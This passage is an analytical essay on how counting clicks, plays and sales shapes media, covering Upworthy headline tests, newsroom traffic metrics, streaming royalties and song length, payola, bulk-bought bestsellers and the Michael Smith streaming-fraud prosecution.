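A bigger problem is that users in the model know whether an item is worth their time before they consume it. Immorlica and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification. It leaves out most of the problem with clickbait, since a misleading title works only because the reader can't yet see what is behind it. If the viewer in the example found out about the tricks only after clicking, Ben could win with nine units of tricks and no quality, because he would no longer need to offer something worth watching to get the click.

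For clickbait, Immorlica and colleagues suggest a different reading, in which a user whose utility falls below zero quits the platform. This still limits tricks, but probably less strictly. A viewer may put up with many disappointing videos before she quits, and then every maker on the platform loses her, including those who never misled her. Each maker therefore bears only a small part of the loss caused by a misleading title. A newspaper with regular readers has more to lose, because they learn how far to trust its headlines. The game lasts only one round, so it leaves out reputation.

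### Testing headlines at Upworthy

Clickbait usually means a title that promises more than the article delivers, such as "What happens next will shock you", an example mentioned in Stanford News' *What this Stanford scholar learned about clickbait will surprise you* (2018). Many of these titles rely on a curiosity gap, which means they give readers just enough information to make them curious but leave out what they want to know.

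Upworthy, an American website founded in 2012, became famous for such headlines, including "1 Little Girl, 5 Cartoons, And 1 Heartbreaking Answer". The reader learns that a question had a sad answer, but has to click to find out what the question and answer were.

Upworthy chose its headlines through A/B tests, which randomly show visitors different versions of the same thing. Its editors commonly had to write 25 headlines for a story and then test the most promising few. The site recorded each headline's click-through rate, which is the number of clicks divided by the number of times visitors saw the headline. Upworthy tested four headlines for the story about the cartoons. The best had a rate of 1.10% and the worst 0.66%, so the choice of headline alone could bring in two-thirds more readers.

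*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 22,743 of these experiments, run between January 2013 and April 2015. They tested about 105,000 versions of stories, which visitors saw more than 370 million times and clicked about 5.7 million times. Some experiments varied only the picture, so the main analysis used the 12,448 that compared different headlines. These contained 53,699 headlines with 205 million views. The researchers registered their hypotheses before they received these data.

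For a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, and each additional positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These changes are relative, so one negative word would raise the average rate of 1.39% to about 1.42%, or three more clicks for every 10,000 views. That is small for a single story but could matter to a site with millions of visitors. Upworthy presented itself as a source of positive news, but its readers clicked more often on headlines with negative words.

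Words associated with sadness increased clicks, words associated with fear reduced them, and words associated with anger had no clear effect. Robertson and colleagues had expected both fear and anger to increase clicks. They suggest that these emotions may matter more for sharing, which is public, than for reading, which is private. Another study, *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media*, points out that if negative articles are shared more, journalists have a reason to write more of them.

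Random assignment makes it clear that one headline attracted more clicks than another, but less clear that a particular word was responsible. Upworthy's editors didn't add words like "awful" at random, so a headline with a negative word may also have been more specific or left a wider curiosity gap.

Each test was also rather noisy. In the main sample, the average headline had about 3,800 views and 52 clicks. Two equally attractive headlines would differ by ten clicks or more about a third of the time by chance. An editor who picks the most-clicked of four headlines is therefore selecting partly for luck, which also helps put records at the top of a chart.

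Upworthy's later headlines got fewer clicks. Robertson and colleagues suggest that its headline style worked best when it was new. If so, readers can learn to ignore a trick. But Upworthy's audience and the platforms that sent it readers were changing, and Facebook altered its rules in response to sites like it, which may also explain the decline.

### What happens after the click

All the headlines in a test led to the same story, so the test rewarded only getting more people to open that story, not improving it. This can still help readers. If an excellent report on prison conditions has a dull headline, a better headline brings in people who would otherwise have missed the report, and the extra clicks reflect that benefit.

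The extra readers a vaguer headline attracts may be less suited to the article than those it would have had anyway. Suppose a plain headline attracts 100 readers, of whom 80 are glad they read the story, and a vaguer one attracts 170, of whom 90 are glad. A test that compares click-through rates picks the vaguer headline, which produces ten more satisfied readers and sixty more disappointed ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much a wasted minute matters compared with a good article, which click-through rates don't measure.

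A click count doesn't measure whether people read past the first paragraph, believed what they read or felt cheated. Robertson and colleagues are careful to make no claims about what readers experienced. Time spent reading would be somewhat more informative, though someone may spend several minutes looking for the answer the headline promised.

### News quality on seven platforms

Likes and shares come after people have seen a post, so they might be expected to favour better journalism than clicks do. *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* (Mosleh, Allen and Rand, 2025) examines this using nearly 11 million posts with links to news sites, most from January 2024. The posts came from X, Bluesky, Truth Social, Gab, GETTR, Mastodon and LinkedIn. The researchers rated the quality of each news source by combining judgements from fact-checkers, journalists and academics.

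Mosleh and colleagues compared posts by the same user, because people who link to unreliable sites may also have more followers or write catchier posts. On all seven platforms, a user's posts tended to get more likes and reshares when they linked to lower-quality sites. Across the platforms combined, posts linking to the lowest-quality sites got about 7% more engagement than the same user's posts linking to the highest-quality ones.

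Engagement-based ranking can't be the whole explanation, because the pattern was particularly strong on Mastodon, which shows posts in chronological order. Readers may prefer to engage with news that is novel, negative or moralising. On X, the only platform with data on views, low-quality links also got more views, but that relationship was only a fifth as strong as the one with engagement.

People still shared far more links to high-quality news, and it received more engagement in total. The gap seems to come more from weak engagement with links to a few well-known papers, such as the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*, than from unusually popular unreliable sites. It remained after the researchers accounted for paywalls. Perhaps followers had often seen these stories elsewhere, so another link to them added little.

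The study rates publishers rather than individual articles, and a reliable publisher can run a dull story. It leaves out Facebook, YouTube, Instagram and TikTok, and it doesn't show that any publisher lowered its standards to get more engagement. It does suggest that judging stories by likes per post would push a publisher slightly toward unreliable reporting, or at best wouldn't help it tell reliable reporting from unreliable.

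### Traffic figures at Gawker

Whether journalists respond to that push depends partly on how their employers use the figures. *The Traffic Factories* (Petre, 2015) examines two contrasting American newsrooms. Gawker Media, a network of blogs, displayed its most-read stories on a constantly updated screen called the Big Board. It publicly ranked writers by traffic and paid bonuses based on each site's unique visitors. Because the bonus targets depended on past traffic, a very good month made later targets harder to meet.

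Writers learned to repeat what had worked. One writer's examples were "unhinged" letters, cute things children did and videos of friendships between different species. But they found traffic hard to predict, so they posted as often as possible. One writer, who compared this to buying more lottery tickets, said that posting so often left less time for longer, reported features. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts this result when an employer rewards only one part of a job.

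Gawker then tried to reward writers for having useful conversations with readers, which are harder to count. Management told them to join the comments on at least 80% of their posts, but some writers told Petre that they could easily do this with replies like "great point!" The target raised the number of replies without necessarily producing the conversations that Gawker's owner, Nick Denton, wanted.

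Still, many of Gawker's writers liked working there, and some came back after trying more traditional employers. They felt free to write what they wanted in their own voice, as long as people read it. When commenters abused them, high traffic also reassured writers that they were good at their jobs. Other journalists might have felt differently, since Gawker's staff had chosen to work at a competitive, traffic-driven company.

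By early 2015 Denton was complaining that Gawker's journalists had become "slaves to the Facebook algorithm". He announced that senior editors would choose the best stories to replace a traffic chart on the office wall, and would also decide the bonuses. Petre was sceptical, because Denton had talked about reducing the focus on traffic before without changing much.

### Keeping the figures from reporters

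Petre found almost the opposite arrangement at the *New York Times*, where editors could see detailed traffic figures but most reporters could not. Some staff worried that reporters would start chasing celebrity stories. Petre thinks a more important reason for the restriction was that editors feared reporters would misread the numbers, or use them to challenge decisions about which stories deserved prominence.

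Editors shared figures when it suited them. One wanted to cheer up a reporter who had to cover a World Series baseball game for a blog instead of the printed paper, so he asked for data showing that the blog would have more readers. Reporters found other ways to see the numbers, such as looking over the shoulder of a colleague who had access. The paper later began giving its staff wider access.

Restricting access to the figures shields reporters from one kind of pressure, but it also keeps editors from seeing evidence that they are wrong. *When it comes to chasing clicks, journalists say one thing* (Christin, 2014) quotes the historian Robert Darnton on his time at the *Times* in the 1960s: "We really wrote for one another." A newspaper that ignores its readers can also fail them, and counting how many people read a story is better than guessing from what colleagues thought of it.

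Christin spent more than 400 hours in the newsrooms of six online publications in the United States and France. Many writers told her they didn't care about page views, but she observed that they nearly always checked whether they had made the list of most-read articles.

When Christin compared one American and one French publication, she found that the French writers cared more about clicks, even though French media receive large state subsidies. According to Stanford News, the French writers saw clicks as a sign of their influence on public debate and became fixated on them. The Americans treated traffic more as a technical game, separate from their worth as journalists, while their editors worried about revenue. Two publications can't represent two countries, but the comparison shows that people can feel pressure from a number even when their pay doesn't depend on it.

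### Paying for serious work with popular work

Some journalists wrote only some of their articles for traffic. At one of the sites Christin studied, writers under pressure produced one clickbait piece in every five articles to raise their traffic, which gave them more freedom with the other four.

Gawker tried a similar division of labour across its staff in 2012. Each day, the editor A. J. Daulerio assigned one writer to do nothing but attract traffic, so that the others could spend time on more substantial stories. According to Nieman Lab, the ground rules banned photo galleries and pornographic or racist posts but allowed dancing cats. The arrangement makes sense in Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, because a writer who has only the measurable task that day has no other work to neglect, and the others have no traffic target to distract them.

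Christin and Petre (2020) point out in *Making Peace with Metrics* that printed newspapers did much the same. In the 1970s the *New York Times* added sections on subjects such as homes and gardens, and the advertising helped to pay for foreign and investigative reporting. A low-value article that gets many clicks may therefore help readers indirectly, but only if the owners spend the money it earns on better journalism, which traffic figures don't show.

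Christin and Petre also describe two newsrooms where this kind of compromise broke down. One, a Paris web magazine they call LaPlace, told its staff in 2012 that it would evaluate them by traffic. The journalists objected that this was demoralising and counterproductive, and most eventually left. The magazine had fifteen full-time journalists in 2014 and four in 2018.

The other was Deadspin, a sports site formerly owned by Gawker. In 2019 a private equity firm bought its parent company, and the new chief executive told editors he expected page views to quadruple. Management also told Deadspin to stick to sport, although its editors said other subjects had been good for traffic. Its journalists were used to audience figures, but they thought the new owners were sacrificing the site's style for a quick profit. After management fired the acting editor for resisting, the entire editorial staff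 resigned within days. Traffic then plummeted, as it probably would have on any site that lost all its writers.

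## How payment per play shapes recorded music

Musicians, like Gawker's writers, now earn much of their income from traffic. When people bought records, they paid the same whether they played an album once or wore it out. According to The Economist's *Don’t stop me now* (2019), streaming made up almost half of the recorded music industry's worldwide revenue of $19.1 billion in 2018. Schnidman (2026), in *Playing to the Algorithm*, puts its share of American revenue in 2024 at 84%.

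Subscribers to a streaming service pay a flat monthly fee, and recordings earn money according to how often people play them. One clear advantage over sales is that plays show whether people keep returning to an album, which a label could not learn from a sale. An album that listeners grow to love over ten years also keeps earning for all ten.

A play usually counts once it has lasted 30 seconds, as *Revenue sharing at music streaming platforms* (2023) explains, and listening longer earns the artist nothing extra. Morris (2019) pointed out in *Fortune* that a two-minute song therefore earns as much as an eight-minute one. Of the songs that came up in the 2018 Spotify listening data that Schnidman uses, about 57% played long enough to count, but only 33% played to the end. So listeners abandoned the song in roughly four in ten paid plays.

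### Two ways to divide the money

Most services use pro-rata payment, which divides the whole royalty pool by each recording's share of all plays. Suppose two subscribers each add €7 to the pool in one month. The first plays only artist X, 90 times, and the second plays only artist Y, 10 times. X receives 90% of the pool, or €12.60, and Y receives €1.40, so most of the second subscriber's money goes to an artist she has never played.

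Under user-centric payment, the service divides each subscriber's money separately, so X and Y receive €7 each. A play of X is then worth about 8 cents and a play of Y 70 cents.

Pro-rata payment is based on the assumption that 90 plays are nine times as valuable as 10, and user-centric payment on the assumption that two people who pay the same fee get the same value. Either assumption can be wrong. A subscriber who plays an artist 90 times may love the music, or may leave it on while she works. But user-centric payment at least prevents heavy listeners from deciding where light listeners' money goes.

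Researchers surveyed 3,326 people in Germany in early 2019 to estimate how much money depends on this choice. They asked respondents how long they streamed music, what they paid and how they divided their listening among 20 genres. They then combined the answers with the lengths of 40,000 songs and scaled the results up to Spotify's worldwide payments.

| Genre | Change in yearly royalties under user-centric payment |
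|---|---|
| Rock | +€66 million |
| Metal | +€36 million |
| Classical | +€30 million |
| International pop | −€1.5 million |
| Electronic dance music | −€37 million |
| Hip-hop and rap | −€109 million |

In total, nearly €170 million a year would move between genres. German hip-hop does well under pro-rata payment partly because its fans listen for many hours and its songs are short. Metal songs are about 17% longer than average, so an hour of metal produces fewer plays. These figures come from a simulation that assumes nobody changes their habits, and German listeners may not be representative of Spotify's users elsewhere, so the direction of the changes is more believable than the exact amounts.

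### Why a shorter song might earn more

*The Shapley index for music streaming platforms* (2024) gives a reason to shorten songs. A fan who listens to an artist for 12 minutes produces three plays if the songs last four minutes each and four plays if they last three, so the shorter songs earn the artist a third more for the same listening time.

If every artist did this, total plays would rise by a third but the pool would stay the same size, so each play would be worth a quarter less. Artists would be paid the same as before, and listeners would have shorter songs.

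The incentive to shorten songs also depends on what the listener hears next. If an artist cuts a minute from one song on a mixed playlist of 15 four-minute songs, the artist still gets one play each time the playlist runs. The playlist finishes a minute sooner, which slightly benefits everyone on it. So payment per play gives artists a strong reason to shorten songs only when fans play the same artist for long stretches, as they might with a new album. Morris notes that the average song on Drake's 2018 album was 11% shorter than on his 2016 album.

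User-centric payment would weaken this incentive but not remove it. If a fan plays only one artist, he gets all the royalties from her subscription, however long his songs are. But if she spends an hour on three-minute songs by one artist and an hour on four-minute songs by another, the first gets 57% of those royalties. Paying by the second would remove the advantage of short songs, though it might encourage artists to pad their songs.

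Recommendations may matter more than the payment rule. Schnidman cites reports that Spotify's software favours songs that people finish. A short song is easier to finish, which helps it even on a mixed playlist.

### Hits were short before streaming

Hit songs have become shorter since 2000. The news site Newser, summarising a *Wall Street Journal* article, cites an analysis by the blogger Michael Tauberg that puts the fall at more than 30 seconds. *Why Songs Seem Shorter*, by the data company Chartmetric, reports that the decline continued between 2018 and 2024, with average length falling by at least 17 seconds across the genres it compared and by 29 seconds in hip-hop and Latin music. The growing popularity of hip-hop may have shortened the average hit, but it can't explain why songs in other genres became shorter too.

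Starting the comparison in 2000 makes the shortening of songs look more unusual than it is. Pixel Envy's *The Sound of Streaming Music* notes that many articles about shrinking songs rely on a single data series that begins in that year. It looks further back, to a week in 1972 when a song of about seven minutes topped the American chart and nearly all of the next nine were about three and a half minutes long.

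Schnidman's analysis of American chart hits from 1940 to 2022 gives a longer view. He estimated how average length changed as each new format or technology arrived. Adding up his estimates gives these averages:

| Most recent arrival | Average length of a hit |
|---|---|
| None of those below | 3 min 1 s |
| Vinyl | 2 min 40 s |
| Cassettes | 3 min 30 s |
| CDs | 4 min 23 s |
| Paid downloads | 4 min 2 s |
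| Streaming in the United States (2011) | 3 min 50 s |
| Spotify's recommender system (2015) | 3 min 26 s |

On these figures, hits after 2015 were about as long as those of the cassette era and much longer than those of the early vinyl era. The longer hits of the CD era were the exception. Hits became about 21 seconds shorter after paid downloads arrived. Payment per play can't explain that part of the fall, because buyers still paid once for a song and could play it as often as they liked.

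The last two steps add up to about 36 seconds, which Schnidman rounds to 40. He says this is a correlation. The analysis counts any change after 2015 as an effect of recommender systems, even if something else caused it. Short-video apps are an obvious alternative cause, because a song that spreads through brief clips needs a section that works in a few seconds. Radio stations have favoured short singles for much longer, which may help explain why hits were short before streaming but does less to explain why they got shorter again.

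Changing tastes seem a less likely cause. Schnidman looked at songs on Spotify's American charts between 2017 and 2021 and found that longer songs became very slightly more popular relative to shorter ones. The data start several years after streaming did, but they give no sign that listeners wanted shorter songs.

### Reaching the singing sooner

If a listener skips a song in the first 30 seconds, that play earns nothing, so a long introduction is risky. The Economist describes a U2 song in which nearly two minutes pass before Bono sings, and quotes a music publisher who says such leisurely introductions have disappeared.

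The musicologist Hubert Léveillé Gauvin measured the introductions of 303 American top-ten singles from 1986 to 2015. Their average length fell from more than 20 seconds to about five. Introductions shortened proportionally much more than songs did, which fits the idea that songwriters now compete harder for attention.

But the period began 25 years before Spotify launched in the United States and ended four years after. If introductions shortened at a steady rate, more than four-fifths of the change came before the launch. Before streaming, listeners could already change radio stations or skip a track on a CD. The 30-second rule gave songwriters a new reason to start quickly, but it probably strengthened a habit they already had.

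### Schnidman's model of Spotify

To get closer to cause and effect, Schnidman built a model of how listeners, Spotify's software and record labels interact. The software influences which songs listeners hear, and listeners either keep listening for at least 30 seconds, skip the song or log off. Schnidman estimated their tastes from 100,000 listening sessions in the summer of 2018. Each label has a finished song and releases it only if its expected revenue over three years covers the cost.

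Schnidman estimated each song's cost by subtracting a typical industry profit margin from its predicted revenue. The median estimate for songs that reached Spotify's American Top 200 was $1.9 million, including marketing.

Because he can't see Spotify's formula, he assumes that it recommends songs people are likely to finish. A song about 68 seconds longer than average has 17% lower odds of being finished, but only 2 to 3% lower odds of being played for 30 seconds. Software that rewards finishing therefore penalises length far more than listeners do when they decide whether to play a song for 30 seconds. Part of the difference arises because a five-minute song gives people more time to press skip.

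Schnidman then asked which of 749 songs released in the first nine months of 2018 would still have been worth releasing if Spotify had recommended music differently. The two alternatives tested were random recommendations and recommendations based only on popularity, much like the bestseller lists in an online music shop.

| | Random | By popularity |
|---|---|---|
| Songs still worth releasing | 501 | 297 |
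| Average length of those songs | 210 seconds | 209 seconds |
| Average length of the songs that drop out | 202 seconds | 206 seconds |
| Change in listeners' welfare | −1.9% | −5.3% |

In Schnidman's model, the songs that survive under random recommendations average 8 seconds longer than the songs that drop out. Schnidman concludes that released songs would be 8 seconds longer without the recommender system, but the surviving songs are less than 3 seconds longer than the average for all 749 songs, which is about 207 seconds. That difference is very small compared with the fall in hit length since 2000. Tempo matters much more in the model, where the surviving songs average 140 beats a minute and the others 94.

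Labels in the model can release a song or hold it back, but they can't shorten it or move the chorus earlier. The model therefore covers only how recommendations change which songs are released. If artists also rewrite songs to suit the recommendation software, the full effect on song length could be larger.

The welfare result has a similar limitation. In Schnidman's formula, listeners' welfare rises whenever a song becomes available, even a mediocre one, and falls whenever one disappears. Both alternatives to personal recommendations make some songs unprofitable, so the formula must show a loss for both. The size of the loss is informative only if the model is right about how much listeners would miss those songs. The loss is also measured in utility, not money, so 1.9% doesn't mean that people would pay 1.9% less for the service.

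The estimates have changed a lot as Schnidman has revised his methods. The table compares his 2024, 2025 and latest versions.

| Version | Cost of a Top 200 song | Extra length with random recommendations | Welfare loss with random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $80,000 | 8 seconds | 4% |
| August 2025 | $170,000 | 33 seconds | 4% |
| May 2026 | $1.9 million | 8 seconds | 2% |

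The estimated welfare loss from recommending by popularity also fell, from 16% in the first version to about 5% in the latest, so the exact figures aren't yet very reliable. In all three versions, personal recommendations increase the number of songs released and leave listeners better off, but the formula makes the second result follow from the first.

A more direct test would compare similar artists before and after one service changed its payment rule while others did not. SoundCloud, a smaller service, has introduced user-centric payment, but artists who earn most of their money elsewhere have little reason to write differently for it. A switch by Spotify would be a much better test.

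### Music for sleeping and working

People also use streaming services for sounds they barely listen to. A subscriber who plays recordings of rain for eight hours while she sleeps produces 160 plays if each track lasts three minutes, or about 930 if each lasts 31 seconds. Someone who listens closely to a twelve-song album produces 12. Under pro-rata payment, the sleeper therefore directs at least thirteen times as much money as the album listener.

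A play count records how much people use a recording, which doesn't show how much they would miss it. Someone who plays a recording of rain at night might sleep badly without the sound, and might give up an album first if she had to choose. But one recording of rain is much like another, so if hers disappeared, she could replace it in a few seconds, while a favourite singer would be harder to replace.

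Spotify seems to accept part of this argument. In late 2023 it announced that it would treat noise tracks differently when paying royalties, according to *New methods to compensate artists in music streaming platforms* (2025). Schnidman adds that some kinds of track now have to play for more than 30 seconds to earn anything.

A person who chooses a mood playlist such as "calm piano" may not notice who is playing. If a service can get suitable tracks for less than other music, it can save money by using them instead. Schnidman cites a theoretical model by Bourreau and Gaudin in which a platform steers listeners towards songs with lower royalties, even when other songs suit them better.

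The journalist Liz Pelly has reported on a Spotify programme called Perfect Fit Content. According to the technology news site Slashdot's account of her reporting, Spotify worked with production companies and music libraries that supplied tracks under the names of obscure or invented artists. A former employee told her that Spotify's leaders thought most listeners just wanted "a soundtrack to a moment in their day".

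Spotify has disputed parts of this story. When similar reports appeared in 2017, the company said that it had never created fake artists, did not own the music and paid royalties on every track. It also denied Pelly's claim that it had encouraged staff to add Perfect Fit Content to playlists. These replies do not settle whether Spotify got some of the music on cheaper terms, which would give it a reason to favour that music.

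Pelly's reporting is better evidence about Spotify's incentives than about listeners' experience. If someone wants quiet piano while she reads, a commissioned piece may serve her as well as one by an independent pianist. The pianist loses income either way. Listeners lose too if the cheap tracks are duller, or if she would have discovered a musician she loved. A low skip rate wouldn't settle this, because people rarely skip music they aren't listening to. (Tracks generated by AI make such playlists cheaper still to fill.)

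### Measuring the quality of a year's music

The economist Joel Waldfogel offers some of the best evidence against the idea that digital technology has ruined recorded music. In 2012 he asked whether new music had become worse since 1999, when the file-sharing service Napster appeared and the industry's revenue began a long decline. If falling revenue reduced the amount of good music, later years should have produced fewer records that people valued.

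One of his measures used critics' lists of the best albums, made years after release. The others used airplay and sales to see how well the music of each year lasted. Older songs usually get less airplay, so he compared music from different years at the same age. Suppose songs from 1990 received 4% of all airplay when they were five years old, and songs from 2000 received 6% at that age. By this measure, 2000 was the better year. In simplified form, his statistical model is

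log(share of airplay) = effect of age + quality of release year + noise

Waldfogel found no decline in the quality of music after Napster, and the measures based on airplay and sales suggested an improvement. These measures are more informative than a weekly chart because a song has to keep its audience for years to do well on them. The critics' lists are a further check that doesn't rely on counting plays or purchases, although critics have fashions of their own.

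Quality could hold up while revenue fell because recording and distributing music became much cheaper. More musicians could release songs, and nobody could reliably predict which would be good. Luis Aguiar and Waldfogel later estimated the value of this extra variety. According to Schnidman's summary, tripling the number of songs benefits listeners nearly 20 times as much when labels predict quality imperfectly as when they predict it perfectly. The benefit is larger because some of the extra songs turn out to be among the best, whereas labels that predicted perfectly would already have released those.

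Waldfogel's original study mostly covers the years before streaming became dominant. It is good evidence that file-sharing and cheap recording did not lower the quality of new music, but it can't show how payment per play affected music later.

More recent figures are harder to interpret. *音乐圈何以如此怀旧？* (2026), an article about nostalgia in music on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that songs more than ten years old made up about a third of Spotify plays in the first four months of 2026. Songs less than two years old filled more than 90% of places in Spotify's global top 50 in 2019 and 2020, but 68.8% in early 2026.

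One possible explanation is that new songs are worse. Another is that old songs now fade more slowly, because a hit from 1985 is as easy to play as one from last Friday. Waldfogel's method assumes that music loses its audience at the same rate in every period, so slower fading would wrongly appear as a decline in new music. Huxiu also reports that songs now stay in Spotify's Top 200 for more than a year on average, compared with about six months in 2019. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that streaming has filled the charts with songs people quickly tire of.

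The evidence therefore shows a change in form much more clearly than a loss of value. Hits are shorter than they were in 2000, and by 2015 their introductions were much shorter than in the 1980s. Payment per play probably contributed, but nobody has convincingly separated its effect from those of downloads, recommendations and short video. A shorter song is also not necessarily worse. In Schnidman's 2024 version, the songs that best matched listeners' estimated tastes averaged 197 seconds, compared with 208 for an ordinary selection, a difference that could be due to chance. Those songs were much more acoustic and less energetic, however, so if Spotify was steering listeners away from music they would have preferred, the sound of the songs may be a greater concern than their length.

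## Bought and faked demand

Sellers can raise a count without pleasing anyone more, by paying for exposure, buying their own product or inventing customers. Paid exposure distorts the count least, because real people still decide whether to buy what they have heard. When a label buys its own album, no customer makes that decision, although the shop does sell a copy. Plays generated by a program with nobody listening make the count false.

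### Paying for airplay

In the 1950s American radio could turn a record into a hit, so labels gave disc jockeys cash, gifts or a share of a song's royalties to play their records. No federal law specifically banned this practice, known as payola. After exposing rigged television quiz shows in late 1959, a subcommittee of the House of Representatives held hearings on payola in early 1960. Several disc jockeys testified that labels had paid them only for advice or for listening to records. Alan Freed, who had popularised the term "rock and roll", lost his job at the New York station WABC after refusing to sign a statement that he had never taken payola. He later pleaded guilty to commercial bribery. Dick Clark, the host of *American Bandstand*, sold his stakes in music companies and kept his job.

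Later in 1960, Congress made it a crime for a station to take money for playing a record without telling its listeners. Payment is still legal if the station discloses it.

In 1979 the economist Ronald Coase argued that payola, the practice of paying disc jockeys to play records, was a price for scarce airtime. Airplay sells records, so labels will compete for it. If they can't pay disc jockeys, they will spend the money on other promotion or release more records, hoping one gets played. Listeners may be no better off. Music publishers had paid singers to perform their songs since the 1890s and had tried more than once to agree to stop. Coase thought such bans mainly suited established firms, because payment gave newcomers a way in. In the 1950s these newcomers were often small labels with rock and roll records.

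Selling airplay to the highest bidder can also get good records played. If a week of airplay would sell 5,000 extra copies of a ballad or 2,000 of a novelty song, and each label earns 50 cents a copy, the ballad's label can bid up to $2,500 and its rival only $1,000. The slot then goes to the record that more people want once they have heard it. But the bids depend on extra profit, which is affected by contracts as well as by listeners. If the novelty singer has signed away her royalties and her label earns $1.50 a copy, it can bid $3,000 and win the slot.

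The better objection is that hidden payment makes airplay a less reliable signal. Suppose a listener likes six in ten of the records a disc jockey chooses by taste, but only two in ten of new records in general. If he secretly sells half his slots to labels with ordinary records, she will like only four in ten of what he plays. She can't tell which records were paid for, so she trusts all of them less, including the ones he chose by taste. If he announces which ones are paid for, she can still rely on the others. Coase could reply that a station that plays bad records loses its audience, and this does limit the damage. But when the disc jockey keeps the money and the station bears the loss, he has reason to sell more slots than the station would like.

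The 1960 law therefore targets the more harmful part of the practice, but didn't end it. In 2005 the record company Sony BMG paid $10 million to settle an investigation by New York's attorney general into gifts to radio stations and their staff. The company had also hired people to pose as fans and phone stations to request its songs.

Spotify's Discovery Mode, announced in 2020, is a newer way to pay for exposure. A label picks songs for the software to favour and accepts a lower royalty on the resulting plays. On Coase's view, the lower royalty is an ordinary price for exposure. The objection to hidden payment still applies insofar as listeners can't tell which recommendations these deals have affected.

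### Buying one's own book

After the switch to scanned sales in 1991, labels had less to gain from flattering the shop staff who had compiled chart reports. But a scanner records a copy bought by the label the same way as one bought by a fan. Buying its own albums also costs a label less than the retail price suggests. If it buys 1,000 copies of a £10 album and the shop keeps £3 of each sale, £7,000 comes back to the label. The net cost is £3,000 plus the cost of making the discs, which the label can give away or resell.

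A purchase normally shows that somebody expected the album to be worth its price to listen to, but these purchases show only that the label expected a better chart position to be worth £3,000. The label may have been right, since a high position brings press coverage and shelf space. False popularity can also become partly real, as it did for most songs in Salganik and Watts's upside-down charts.

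For some authors the position is worth even more. In 1995 *BusinessWeek* reported that Michael Treacy and Fred Wiersema had bought more than 10,000 copies of their management book, *The Discipline of Market Leaders*, through shops around the United States. They denied any wrongdoing. A consultant who can call himself a bestselling author can charge more for speeches, so he may profit even if nobody reads the copies he bought.

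The *New York Times* began printing a dagger beside books for which shops reported bulk orders. This is a sensible compromise, because some bulk orders are for real readers, as when a company buys 500 copies for its staff. It works less well against people who split a large order into small ones. In 2013 the *Wall Street Journal* described a firm, ResultSource, that arranged such purchases for authors. One client's business book, *Leapfrogging*, entered the *Journal*'s list at number three, and its sales fell by 99% the following week.

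The *Times* collects its sales figures from shops it doesn't name, which makes them harder for a buying campaign to target. In August 2017 an unknown novel, *Handbook for Mortals*, reached number one on its young adult list. Booksellers told people investigating the book that callers had placed large orders after asking whether the shop reported to the *Times*. The paper removed the book within a day.

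### Albums sold with T-shirts and tickets

A label can also get people to buy an album they didn't set out to buy. In 2004 Prince gave a copy of *Musicology* to everyone who came to his concerts and included its cost in the ticket price. *Billboard* counted these copies as sales on its album chart, but then changed its rules for later tours so that such copies would count only if fans could choose a ticket without the album.

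By the late 2010s musicians were bundling albums with T-shirts, hats and early access to tickets. In 2019 *Billboard* refused to count many copies of a DJ Khaled album sold with energy drinks, and the album entered the chart at number two, behind Tyler, the Creator's *Igor*. In January 2020 *Billboard* required sellers to offer the merchandise on its own at a lower price. That didn't work well enough, so from October 2020 *Billboard* counted a bundled album only if the seller presented the album as an optional addition to the merchandise or ticket.

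This last rule follows the logic of revealed preference. A buyer who pays $5 to add an album to a $40 shirt presumably values the album at $5 or more, but if the shirt costs $40 either way, taking the album isn't evidence of wanting it. The rule doesn't prevent fans from buying several copies on purpose. Korean pop albums often contain randomly chosen photographs of the band, and a fan may buy six copies to get the picture she wants. She may well love the music, but the chart counts her six times. In 2023, *Billboard* also began counting some packages of merchandise and music again.

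### From upload to payout

Streaming fraud needs no customers at all. It usually works like this:

1. The fraudster uploads songs through a distributor, a company that delivers music from artists to streaming services.
2. He opens accounts in false names, or takes over accounts that belong to other people.
3. Software plays his songs on those accounts, usually for at least the 30 seconds that a play needs to count.
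4. The service adds up the month's plays, divides its royalty pool in proportion and pays the distributor, which passes on his share.

Let *R* be the pool, *N* the number of real plays and *F* the number of fake ones. Without fraud, each real play earns *R*/*N*. With it, every play earns *R*/(*N* + *F*), so the fraudster collects

*R* × *F*/(*N* + *F*)

and real artists lose the same amount. With 950 million real plays and 50 million fake ones, he takes 5% of the pool and everyone else's royalties fall by 5%. No particular artist can see the theft in her own figures, because her plays haven't changed.

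The fake accounts pay subscription fees, which add a little to the pool, but pro-rata payment lets each account direct far more money than it puts in. The US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024) includes an email from October 2017 in which a musician from North Carolina worked out his income from 1,040 accounts. Each could play about 636 songs a day, or one every two and a quarter minutes without a break, for a total of 661,440 plays a day. At half a cent a play, he expected about $99,000 a month, or $95 for each account.

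Smith mostly used family plans, which then cost about $15 a month for up to six people, so an account could cost as little as $2.50 a month. Under user-centric payment, each account could have earned him no more than its own fee, and the scheme would have lost money. A fraudster could still profit by playing his songs on accounts that real subscribers were paying for.

### The case against Michael Smith

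Smith's main difficulty was finding enough songs. A billion plays of one unknown song would attract attention immediately, but spread over 50,000 songs they come to 20,000 each, which is unremarkable. He told two associates in 2018 that "we need a TON of content with small amounts of Streams". He tried using a music publicist's catalogue and then selling fake plays to other musicians, but neither gave him enough material.

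That year Smith began working with the head of an AI music company, who soon supplied thousands of songs a week and eventually hundreds of thousands in total. The supplier wrote that the songs were "instant music", not "music". In return the company was to receive the greater of $2,000 a month or 15% of the songs' revenue. Smith gave the songs randomly generated titles such as "Zygotic Washstands" and credited them to artists such as "Calm Knuckles".

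Smith paid for the accounts with debit cards in false names and routed them through virtual private networks to hide that they all ran from his home. According to WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026), the accounts produced 80.9 million plays in one month of 2023. In February 2024 he boasted of more than four billion plays and $12 million in royalties since 2019, which is about 0.3 cents a play.

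The indictment put the proceeds at more than $10 million. Smith pleaded guilty in March 2026 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and on 6 October a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, the department announced in *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (Cooke, 2026) reports that prosecutors had asked for nearly four years and that Smith agreed to return $8 million. His was the first US conviction for streaming fraud, though someone had already been convicted in Denmark.

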